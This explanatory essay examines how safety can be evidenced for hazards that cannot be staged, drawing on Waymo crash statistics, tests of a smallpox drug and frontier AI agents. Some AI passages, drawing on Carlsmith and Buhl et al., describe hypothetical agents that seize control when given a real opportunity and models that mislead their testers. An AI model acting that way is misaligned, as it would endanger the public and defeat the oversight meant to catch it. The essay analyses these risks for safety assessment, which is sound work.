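# Evidence of safety in hazardous situations that cannot be tested directly

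## Hazards that cannot be produced for a test

People usually test a system's safety by putting it in the situation that worries them and watching what happens. Car makers drive cars into barriers. Drug companies give a new drug to patients who have the disease and compare them with patients who did not get it. But testers cannot create some dangerous situations, and clearly should not create some of the others. Whoever decides whether to release the system must then rely on indirect evidence, such as records of ordinary use, simulations, animal experiments and staged emergencies. This problem is old in medicine and nuclear power, and has come up again with driverless cars and frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

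A hazardous situation is one in which a wrong action by the system can cause serious harm, such as when a child runs out in front of a driverless car. In January 2026, a driverless car run by Waymo struck a child who had run out in front of it in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, according to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the file that the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened on the collision.

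A medical example is a smallpox patient who receives a drug that no smallpox patient has ever taken. The "wrong action" here is the drug's failure to stop the disease. The review *Tecovirimat* reports that smallpox killed nearly 300 million people in the 20th century. The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, but illegal stockpiles or laboratory synthesis could bring it back, so governments want a drug for it, and one called tecovirimat exists.

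The last example is an AI agent, a model that acts on its own through software tools, with a real opportunity to cause mass harm. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls contexts in which an AI could go rogue and succeed "dangerous inputs". His earlier essay, *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, distinguishes cases where one agent could take over alone, where several agents would have to coordinate to do so, and where several agents' separate grabs for power would add up to a takeover without coordination. Testing one agent by itself would miss the last two possibilities, even if the test were safe to run.

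### Why the situation goes unsampled

Some hazards cannot be produced for a test because doing so would wrong someone. To learn directly how often a car hits a running child, an experimenter would have to send children into traffic. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced the same problem with drugs against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents. A normal trial would mean giving healthy people a potentially lethal or permanently disabling agent, and FDA's *New Drug and Biological Drug Products* (2002) treats that as unethical even if they volunteer.

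Some hazardous situations are too rare or too expensive to produce for a test. The physicist Alvin Weinberg gave a classic example in his 1980s essay *Science and Its Limits*. To show with 95 percent confidence whether 100 millirems of radiation, a very small dose, causes mutations in mice, researchers would have to examine many millions of mice. This is possible in principle, but nobody will do it, and the step from mice to people would still be uncertain. Demonstrating safety by driving alone would likewise take millions or billions of miles, according to *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025).

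Sometimes the test itself would cause the catastrophe. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". A developer cannot check that an AI will refuse a real chance to seize control without risking that it accepts, and if it does, nobody gets to correct the error and try again. This differs from the ethical obstacle because even if everyone on Earth consented to the test, a failure could leave nobody able to learn from it.

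| Example | Would producing it wrong someone? | Is it too rare or costly? | Would the test be the catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child runs out in front of a driverless car | Yes | Yes, on ordinary roads | No |
| Drug for smallpox | Yes | Yes, there are no patients | Possibly, if the virus spread beyond the trial |
| AI agent with a real opportunity for mass harm | Yes, everyone at risk | In part, since some circumstances do not exist yet | Yes |

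What can still be tested depends on why the hazard cannot be produced. The ethical objection to the car test is that it would endanger a child, so a dummy can take the child's place while the braking is tested. Researchers cannot ethically infect people with smallpox to test a drug, but they can still give the drug to healthy volunteers. The FDA expected most products of this kind to go through ordinary human safety studies, with animals replacing people only in tests of whether the drug works. This leaves a small gap, because studies of volunteers without the disease cannot detect a harmful interaction between the disease and the drug.

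AI agents are the hardest case to test safely, because removing the danger changes what the developer wants to learn, which is how the agent acts when the danger is real. Carlsmith adds that fewer tests are safe as agents improve, since an agent that was good enough at hacking might be dangerous to run at all behind most of today's cybersecurity. Other situations would be harmless to test but cannot be created, such as a world where someone has already cured cancer. If an agent acts safely once when the danger is real, that is meaningful evidence about the developer's methods, but it does not settle how the agent will act when it first gets a different set of dangerous opportunities.

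### Exposure, failure and severity

Road-vehicle engineers define risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it is. For a system that meets many kinds of hazardous situation, the simplest version is a sum:

$$R = \sum_i e_i \times p_i \times s_i$$

For each hazardous situation *i*, the exposure *e* is how often the system encounters it, per mile, patient or query. The conditional failure probability *p* is the chance that the system acts unsafely in that situation. The severity *s* is the average harm when the system acts unsafely.

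Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driverless fleet faces only these hazards:

| Hazardous situation | Exposure per million miles | Conditional failure probability | Serious injuries per failure | Serious injuries per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes sharply | 200 | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Child runs out | 2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.010 |
| Driver approaches on the wrong side of a motorway | 0.01 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.004 |
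| Total | | | | 0.016 |

On average, this fleet would have one failure with sharp braking, 0.2 with children and 0.02 with wrong-way drivers every 10 million miles. An engineer who studied its accident reports would therefore mostly read about sharp braking, which accounts for an eighth of the harm. Wrong-way drivers account for a quarter, but would produce an average of one failure every 500 million miles. The total harm also depends heavily on numbers that are hard to check. If the true failure probability with running children were 0.05 instead of 0.01, perhaps because the engineer had measured it with a dummy that was easier to detect than a child, the total would rise from 0.016 to 0.056.

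Each factor is more complicated than a single column can show. A child can run out at different speeds, from different distances, in rain or in sunshine, and the conditional failure probability is an average over all these versions. Zhao and colleagues write this average as an integral over fully specified scenarios, in which each scenario counts as 1 if the car fails and 0 if it does not, weighted by how likely the scenario is in real operation. A tester who picks only hard or only easy scenarios and leaves out the weights will get the wrong probability. The tester must also decide what counts as a failure, such as a death, a crash or a near miss.

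Severity depends on how the system fails. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car in Santa Monica had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it touched the child. A simple count of collisions would not distinguish this impact from one without braking. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on analysing failures in automated driving, recommends estimating severity from the change in speed at impact, using crash statistics that relate it to injuries. Adding all severities together can also be misleading, because a large reduction in minor scrapes can then offset a death. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) avoids this by setting a separate tolerable rate for each level of severity.

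Exposure to a hazard depends partly on the system, so a value measured for one system may not hold for another. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of sheets of ice falling from the roof of a truck onto the car behind. A car whose software prefers motorways will spend more time behind trucks and will meet falling ice more often. The paper raises this point against a worked example in the international standard for the safety of automated driving functions, which assumes that such probabilities are already known from field data. The standard's example also multiplies probabilities along a single chain of events, although several chains can lead to the same injury. The paper instead sums over every known combination of trigger, unsafe behaviour and dangerous event. This sum is an upper bound on the probability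 of harm, because one accident can belong to more than one chain and so be counted more than once.

The formula also applies to the other two examples, though less neatly. Exposure to smallpox is zero today and would jump after an attack, so a health agency cannot estimate it from past cases. The agency can instead hope to learn in advance the conditional failure probability, meaning how often the drug would fail a patient who did fall ill. For the AI agent, severity matters most. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives, as an illustration, a limit of one in ten million per year on the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If an agent had 1,000 real opportunities a year to cause such an event, its chance of taking each one would have to stay below about one in ten billion.

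### The safety case and the linking assumption

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by test results and other evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Buhl and colleagues, it consists of the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases, though critics dispute how much assurance they give. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved regulations for fully autonomous driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls them the first global regulations of this kind, and *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) describes them as built around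 a safety-case approach.

When nobody can produce the hazardous situation, every safety case contains a linking assumption that behaviour in the test is evidence of behaviour in the real situation. For the car, it might be that the software responds to a foam dummy as it would to a child. For the drug, it is that a treatment that saves infected animals would also save infected people. For the agent, it is that a model that turns down harmless chances to misbehave would also turn down a real one.

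More testing does not by itself make a linking assumption safer. When a commenter on the FDA's draft rule asked why studies in a single species would not be enough, the agency replied that the issue was whether animal results predict the human response, which is separate from whether the animal results are credible. Repeating a monkey study ten times gives stronger evidence of the effect in monkeys, but does not show whether humans would respond the same way. The FDA also acknowledged "countless examples" of treatments that worked in animals and then failed in people.

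It can be reasonable to trust a system in a situation it has never faced. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him, although the friend has never had the chance, and engineers landed people on the moon without a full rehearsal. Such confidence presumably rests on knowing a great deal about people or rockets, and developers know much less about why an AI model does what it does. Carlsmith also raises the possibility that a model may be trying to mislead the tester, which is not a concern in tests with foam dummies or monkeys.

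Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a current model that avoids this difficulty by arguing that the model could not cause catastrophic harm even if it tried. In the formula, such a model has no exposure because it never has a real opportunity to cause that harm. Once a model is capable enough, the developer has to argue that safeguards would stop it or that it would not use its abilities that way. The second argument concerns the conditional failure probability, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of such capable systems.

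### What each kind of evidence measures

The methods in use differ in which factor of the formula they inform:

- Accident-free operation puts a limit on exposure and conditional failure probability multiplied together, without separating them.
- Replay, which means re-running a recorded event with a different system in place of the original one, bears on conditional failure probability and often on severity as well.
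- Generated scenarios, which a computer model produces and nobody has recorded in the world, let a tester estimate conditional failure probability in situations missing from the records.
- Rare-event sampling steers simulations towards failures and then corrects for the steering, so as to estimate a conditional failure probability too small to find by ordinary sampling.
- Extrapolation takes the frequency of mild events, such as near misses, and projects from it the frequency of severe ones.
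- A proxy is a safer subject, disease, task or measure that researchers study in place of the dangerous one, usually to estimate conditional failure probability.
- Constructed scenarios are staged situations that look dangerous or tempting while the tester prevents real harm, and they too aim at conditional failure probability.

Most of these methods do not measure exposure, which has to be found from other sources. This matters when a team judges its progress by the number of faults it finds and fixes. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60 percent of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults may barely change the overall risk unless the failures are very severe.

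### Hazards nobody has listed

The child, the smallpox patient and the AI agent with a dangerous opportunity are known hazards, which people can describe in detail even when they cannot stage them. Other hazards are missing from the test plan because nobody has thought of them. The formula omits these too, because it adds up only the situations that someone has listed. Putze and colleagues derive their ceiling by assuming that harm arises only from combinations already identified.

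Nuclear engineers faced this problem early and developed probabilistic risk assessment, which lists the sequences of equipment failures and human errors that could lead to an accident and estimates a probability for each. They may know how often a valve sticks, but as Weinberg wrote in *Science and Its Limits*, they can never be certain they have found every relevant sequence. The best-known study, which Norman Rasmussen led in 1975, put the median probability of a core melt at 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Reactors of the same general type as Three Mile Island's had operated for a total of about 700 reactor-years when its core melted. If Rasmussen's median was right, the chance of a melt by then was roughly 3 percent.

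That suggests the list was incomplete but does not prove it. Rasmussen allowed for an error of about a factor of ten, which would raise the chance to around 30 percent, and the reactor at Three Mile Island differed from the ones in the study. Weinberg thought that only accumulated operating experience could show whether such an assessment was adequate. Replay can draw on surprises that have already been recorded, and a scenario generator may occasionally produce a new one. Of the three, only ordinary operation regularly puts a system in situations nobody had described beforehand, and does so at their real frequency.

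## What accident-free operation can and cannot show

The simplest evidence that a system is safe is a long record of ordinary use without an accident. A short calculation shows how long the record has to be. Suppose that a system has the same small probability *p* of failing in every trial, where a trial may be a mile, a patient or a query, and that no trial affects the next. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

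$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how common an event could be when it has not occurred in a sample. If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial has a particular bad reaction, as many as one patient in 1,000 could still be prone to it.

### How many miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

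The required mileage rises if somebody dies along the way. The upper bound on the death rate is 4.74 divided by the miles driven after one death, and 6.30 divided by the miles driven after two. Counting one death per fatal crash, the fleet would need about 435 million miles with one fatal crash and 578 million with two. Even cars with half the human death rate would have only about a 22 percent chance of covering the first 275 million miles without a death.

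Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far more driving. If their true death rate were 20 percent below the human rate, Kalra and Paddock calculate that 5 billion miles would give a 50 percent chance of demonstrating the difference, and 11 billion an 80 percent chance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates of this kind for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not apply to the 275 million figure, which comes from the binomial distribution. It also matters little at 5 billion miles, because about 43 deaths would be expected over that distance, enough for the normal distribution to be reasonably accurate.

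The software researcher Derek Jones objected to the fleet of 100 cars in a mailing-list exchange that Chambers (2025) reproduces in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, while the fleet of 100 would take about 400 years. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation, which a regulator has to decide before 100,000 cars are on the road.

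### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars have since driven about as far as the smallest of these requirements. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's online safety data. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 predicted by the human benchmark. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to luck. If the benchmark is exact, even the 95 percent upper bound for a count of three would mean 87 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had.

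The comparison therefore depends mostly on the benchmark. Waymo builds it from police-reported crashes and official mileage for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where they drive most, because crash rates vary widely within a city. The benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix.

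Some choices probably make Waymo look worse than it is. Human drivers fail to report many crashes, and the serious-crash benchmark includes no correction for this. Others may flatter it:

- The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Beating it is a lower standard than beating an attentive driver, which Waymo has tested separately by simulating collisions with a model of one.
- The mileage data do not allow an adjustment for time of day.
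- Both sides of the comparison leave out vehicles that nothing touched, so it would miss a crash that a Waymo caused between two other cars.
- Waymo takes the severity of a crash from the police report and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get one. With a count of about three, three such cases that turned out to be serious would double it, though Waymo would still be about 90 percent below the benchmark.
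- Waymo's cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. This cannot explain most of the difference, because airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed.

Critics have also asked for more independent evaluations, Quartz reports, because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published one in July 2026, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It started with 1,692 federal crash records from several driverless-car companies, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, so a raw count would have made driverless cars look far worse than human drivers. The researchers removed duplicates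 and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads in driverless mode or under test. They then judged from each of the remaining 736 reports whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

About 22 percent of the reports passed that test, including 64 crashes of Waymo cars with no driver. Over about 50 million miles, those 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent). The judgement about calling the police is subjective, and the mileage still came from Waymo. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Still, a different team using a different method also found a large advantage for Waymo.

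### Deaths

Waymo does not compare deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a difference to be statistically significant. It includes fatal crashes in the serious-crash category, regardless of who was at fault or who died, if the Waymo car made contact with something while it was moving or in traffic.

By Waymo's definition, two fatal crashes belong in its count of about three, though neither seems to have begun with an unsafe action by the software. In January 2025 an SUV ran at high speed into vehicles waiting at a red light in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo, and one person died. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* calls it the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless car. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist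 in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo and died after another car struck the motorcycle. According to the crash report to NHTSA, the Waymo was moving at 8 mph, slowing for a turn and yielding to a pedestrian.

The IIHS data allow a rough comparison. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is not comparable with Kalra and Paddock's 1.09, which counts deaths and includes freeways. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about six fatal crashes in its 271.3 million miles. If the two in San Francisco and Tempe were the only ones, the 95 percent upper bound on Waymo's rate is 2.3 per 100 million miles. That is just above the human rate, so the record suggests that Waymo has fewer fatal crashes but does not quite show it at 95 percent confidence. The IIHS study found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million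 miles, but a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had about 1.1 on average, and none about a third of the time.

### A good total and a rare hazard

A fleet's total record is mostly a record of common situations. In the IIHS study, Waymo's overall crash rate was clearly lower than the human one, but its rate of crashes with cyclists, based on only three crashes, was 1.19 times the human rate. The confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69, so the data were compatible with a rate far below the human one or more than three times as high. More driving has since reduced the uncertainty. Waymo now reports 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected at the human rate.

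Even 271.3 million miles is a short record for rarer hazards. If a hazardous situation arises once every 10 million miles, the fleet would have encountered it about 27 times. Even if it handled all 27 correctly, the upper bound on its conditional failure probability would still be about 10 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other exposures, again assuming a perfect record.

| How often the situation arises | Times met in 271.3 million miles | Upper bound on conditional failure probability |
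|---|---|---|
| Twice per million miles | 543 | 0.6% |
| Once per million miles | 271 | 1.1% |
| Once per 10 million miles | 27 | 10% |
| Once per 100 million miles | About 3 | 63% |
| Once per billion miles | Probably none | No useful bound |

In the previous section's invented fleet, a child ran out twice per million miles and a wrong-way driver appeared once per 100 million. An accident-free record on this scale would give a good deal of evidence about how the fleet handles children running out, but almost none about how it handles wrong-way drivers.

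This could matter even for the overall death rate. A situation that arises once per 10 million miles and kills someone one time in ten adds one death per 100 million miles, close to the entire human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. A fleet with such a fault would have about a 7 percent chance of driving 271.3 million miles without the fault causing a death.

Rare hazards can also become common. If a car has a 10 percent chance of failing in snow, this hardly affects its record in cities where it almost never snows, and Waymo's data come from such cities. Similarly, an absence of smallpox deaths before an outbreak doesn't show that a smallpox drug works. The problem is more extreme for AI agents. A model may answer a billion ordinary queries without causing a catastrophe, but if none of them gave it a real opportunity to cause one, there were no relevant trials. The previous section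 derived an illustrative limit of one in ten billion on the chance that an agent takes each such opportunity. By the rule of three, an agent would have to decline 30 billion real opportunities, without taking any, to support that limit from experience alone.

### Ultra-reliable software

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before developers of driverless cars did. A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running at once.

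Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in 1993 that no statistical shortcut avoids the need for an infeasible amount of testing of life-critical software. Fitting a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs doesn't avoid it, because confirming that the curve holds down to the very low target rate would itself take infeasible testing. Having separate teams write several versions of a program and combining the outputs by vote would help if the versions failed independently, since two versions that each failed once in 100,000 hours would rarely fail together. But experiments had already found that separate teams make overlapping mistakes, and nobody could measure how often the mistakes overlap without observing the very rare joint failures.

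Bev Littlewood and Strigini published a related argument in the same year, in terms of how observation should change an assessor's beliefs. Suppose the assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability that the system runs for another *s* hours without one is

$$P = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and about a 9 percent chance of surviving the next 10,000. An assessor with no other evidence can be reasonably confident only about a period shorter than the one already observed. Strigini says, in the exchange that Chambers reproduces, that the limited flying an aircraft does before certification adds almost no support to a claim of one accident per billion hours. Regulators can see in retrospect that most large airliners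 have been very safe, but at certification they need to know whether a particular new type will be an exception.

### What prior evidence adds

Before a driverless car carries its first passenger, its maker has inspected the design, tested components and run simulations. Strigini thinks it more realistic to ask how much driving adds to the confidence this work supports than to assume complete ignorance at the start. But Bayesian inference normally needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and an assessor who invents the details may make the result too optimistic without noticing.

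Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Littlewood and others developed, needs much less. The assessor commits to one or two statements, and the calculation uses the set of beliefs that gives the least favourable answer while still fitting those statements.

Take the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as the limit, *h*, and suppose that the engineers aimed for a tenth of it, *g*. The assessor has prior confidence θ that they succeeded, meaning that the true rate is *g* or lower. In the worst case, all of that confidence sits exactly at *g*, and all the remaining doubt sits just above *h*, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is no higher than *h* is at least

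$$\frac{\theta e^{-ng}}{\theta e^{-ng} + (1-\theta)e^{-nh}}$$

| Prior confidence that the cars meet the goal | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

An assessor who was already 90 percent confident that the cars are safe enough needs little more than a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to reach 95 percent confidence. One who was 50 percent confident needs slightly more than 275 million. This Bayesian 95 percent is the probability that the cars are safe enough, while Kalra and Paddock's means that cars that are not safe enough would produce such a clean record at most 5 percent of the time.

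A single death can eliminate the advantage. The assessor who was 90 percent confident that the death rate was at or below the goal did not rule out a rate of exactly zero. In the worst case, all of that confidence was in a rate of zero, which the death disproves, and no amount of further driving can restore the confidence. To calculate a required mileage, the assessor has to add a lower limit on the rate, for example by assuming that no car is more than 100 times safer than human drivers. With that limit, reaching 95 percent confidence after one death takes about 496 million miles, compared with 435 million in the ordinary calculation.

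The result also depends on where the 90 percent came from. Strigini concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on prior confidence. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, try to build this prior confidence from quantities that engineers can measure. They use records of human driving to estimate how often a car has to brake for a hazard, and combine this with how often its perception system misses a hazard and for how long. This gives a predicted accident rate without billions of miles of driving. Simulation methods that need far fewer trials can do the same, but in both cases the accuracy of the prediction depends on the accuracy of the model.

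### When the system changes

All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Chambers, a systems engineer, thinks this rules out operating experience as evidence of safety, because changing one line of code or one parameter in a neural network invalidates all the accident-free hours before it. His example is the outage of 2 July 2019 at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, where one faulty firewall rule took down a large part of the web.

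Small changes can have large effects, but most do not, and discarding the whole record after each update would lose useful information. Waymo pools the miles from all its software and hardware releases. It says that splitting them would leave too little data on each, and that studies of automatic emergency braking often pool several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how Waymo's cars have affected road safety so far, but the pooled data are weaker evidence about the release now on the road. In June, Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles up to the end of March, which leaves about 51 million for the following three months. If one release had driven all of those 51 million miles without a fatal crash, the upper bound on its rate of fatal crashes would be 5.9 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate in the IIHS data.

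An assessor can carry over some, but not all, of the confidence in an old release to a new one. Someone who is 95 percent confident that the old release was safe enough, and 90 percent confident that the update did not make it worse, can count on only 85 percent confidence that the new release is safe enough. The 90 percent has to come from testing the update, because miles driven on the old release provide no information about what the update changed. A long series of updates that all turned out well would help, because it is evidence of how well the company develops and checks software.

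Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to operate, and their results varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent below in San Francisco and 3 percent above in Austin, though the Austin figure rests on only two crashes. Part of the gap between Phoenix and San Francisco may come from the comparison, since the study's San Francisco area includes Oakland and other places where Waymo did not drive. In its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo had 94 percent fewer airbag crashes and 86 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, and both differences were statistically significant. It had no serious crashes there, but only 1.2 were expected from the benchmark, and a fleet of average human drivers would have had none about 30 percent of the time. Waymo's advantage in common crashes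 therefore carried over to Atlanta, but evidence on severe crashes will take much longer to collect.

A new version of an AI model can differ from the old one far more than a car does after a software update, because training may change every parameter. The new version may also have opportunities that the old one lacked. For example, if only the new version is good enough at hacking to break into a power grid, even a long accident-free record from the old version includes no cases where the model could have broken in and didn't.

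## Replaying recorded events with a different system

An old system's safety record may not apply to its replacement, but the recorded events are still useful. In a replay, an engineer puts the new system in the old one's place and works out what would have happened. Nobody has to create a new danger, because the child has already run into the road or the patient has already fallen ill. Both systems also face the same event, so neither can appear safer just because it faced an easier one.

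If the new system fails in *k* out of *N* replayed events, *k/N* estimates its conditional failure probability in events of that kind. The estimate is right only if the recording contains everything the new system would have reacted to and the new system behaves in the replay as it would in the world. Most importantly, other people would have to act the same way with the new system as they did in the recording, or the engineer needs a good model of how they would have acted instead.

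Suppose a recording shows a van pulling out in front of a car travelling at 40 mph. If different software had been driving the car at 30 mph, the car would have been farther back at that moment, and the van's driver might have pulled out sooner or more slowly. An engineer who keeps the van on its recorded path assumes that its driver would have done the same thing whatever the car did. This assumption is fairly reasonable for a second or two after the new system takes over, before anyone could react to the difference, but becomes less so the longer the replay runs.

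Recordings of accidents also bias the comparison in favour of the new system. They contain only events in which the original driver crashed, so another driver of the same average ability would probably do better in many of them. They leave out the situations that the original driver handled well and the new system might not. Replaying accidents can therefore show which of them the new system would have prevented, but not which new accidents it would cause.

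### Fatal crashes in Arizona

Waymo published an early replay study of this kind in 2021. Scanlon and colleagues reconstructed how vehicles moved before impact in 72 fatal crashes that human drivers had between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, an area where Waymo was running driverless taxis by 2021. They then ran 91 simulations of these crashes, each with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers.

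In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected move had started the conflict, and it avoided every crash. This is limited evidence of skill because, for example, any driver who stops at red lights would have prevented a crash that began with someone running one. Even if the 52 were a random sample of such crashes, avoiding all of them would only put an upper bound of about 6 percent on the chance of failing in the next one.

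The other 39 simulations were harder, because the software replaced the driver who had to respond to another driver's mistake. It avoided the crash in 82 percent of them and reduced the risk of serious injury in another 10 percent. In the remaining 8 percent, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, much as in the original crash. These results assume that the other driver would have made the same mistake whoever was approaching. That seems likely if that driver never looked, but less likely if they misjudged a gap.

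### A model of an attentive driver

The human drivers were a poor standard of comparison, since all of them had been in a fatal crash. Waymo therefore built a model of a better driver, which it calls NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that no such driver exists, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

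The model has to estimate how quickly this driver would respond. A single fixed reaction time would not work well, because people respond much faster to a child who darts out than to a car ahead that is slowing gradually. Waymo used a method that Engström and colleagues described in 2022, which measures the response time from the moment the scene first departs from what the driver would have expected. It also marks the moment when the evidence becomes too clear for an attentive driver to keep that expectation. The longer the gap between these moments, the longer the modelled driver takes to respond. Engström and colleagues fitted this relationship to recordings of people in real crashes and near-crashes.

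Once the modelled driver has responded, Waymo simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever has the best outcome. A real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome, so this makes the standard harder to beat. Other details, including how to apply the model to some scenarios, depend on expert judgement.

Waymo simulated reconstructed fatal crashes with the responding driver replaced by NIEON, a model of a sober driver who is watching the road. NIEON removed 84 percent of the risk of serious injury, and Waymo's own software removed 93 percent. Any sober driver who was watching the road would therefore have provided most of the benefit in those crashes, although the software left less than half as much risk as NIEON did.

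In its collision avoidance testing, Waymo applies the same comparison to software it is considering for release. Its engineers collect dangerous situations from human crashes and near-crashes, Waymo's own driving, and experts' knowledge of the vehicle and the area. They stage many of these situations on a test track and record what the sensors pick up. Each new version of the software can then run on the recordings, which lets Waymo finish the evaluation within several weeks. A growing share of the tests uses artificial sensor data, which the next section covers.

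To pass, the software has to do at least about as well as NIEON within each group of similar scenarios, such as one type of conflict with cyclists. It can do worse than NIEON in some scenarios. The grouping keeps a good result with cars from hiding a bad one with cyclists. Waymo does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so the results cannot give a crash rate, and Kusano and colleagues do not use them to estimate one. The tests also leave out sensor failures, which Waymo examines separately, and conflicts that the Waymo car starts.

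### The Santa Monica collision

Waymo also used a model of an attentive driver to defend its car's behaviour in the Santa Monica collision, where the child came out from behind a tall SUV. Waymo said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph, whereas its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph.

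The 14 mph figure is sensitive to the modelled response time. If both drivers brake equally hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the whole difference in impact speed comes from Waymo's car starting to brake about 0.3 seconds earlier. A human who responded a tenth of a second sooner than the modelled driver would have hit the child at about 12 mph. That would still favour Waymo, and most real drivers are not always fully attentive.

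NHTSA opened its investigation to find out whether the car had been cautious enough, given that it was near an elementary school at drop-off time with children around. It also planned to examine how Waymo's software is meant to behave near schools, including how fast it drives. Waymo's comparison cannot show whether the car approached cautiously enough, because the modelled human starts in "the same situation", already travelling at 17 mph, and is judged only on what happens after the child appears.

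A rough calculation shows how much the approach speed matters. Take Waymo's figures as exact, and assume that its car began to brake the moment the child appeared, that both drivers brake equally hard, and that the child moves in the same way each time. The impact speeds would then have been:

| Approach speed | Waymo's car | Modelled attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | No contact | 11 mph |
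| 13 mph | No contact | 6 mph |
| 11 mph | No contact | No contact |

On these assumptions, Waymo's car would have stopped in time if it had been going just under 16 mph. A human who had slowed to 13 mph because of the school would have hit the child at about the same speed as the Waymo did, and one who had slowed to 11 mph would not have hit the child at all. If Waymo's car took a moment to begin braking, slowing down beforehand would have helped even more.

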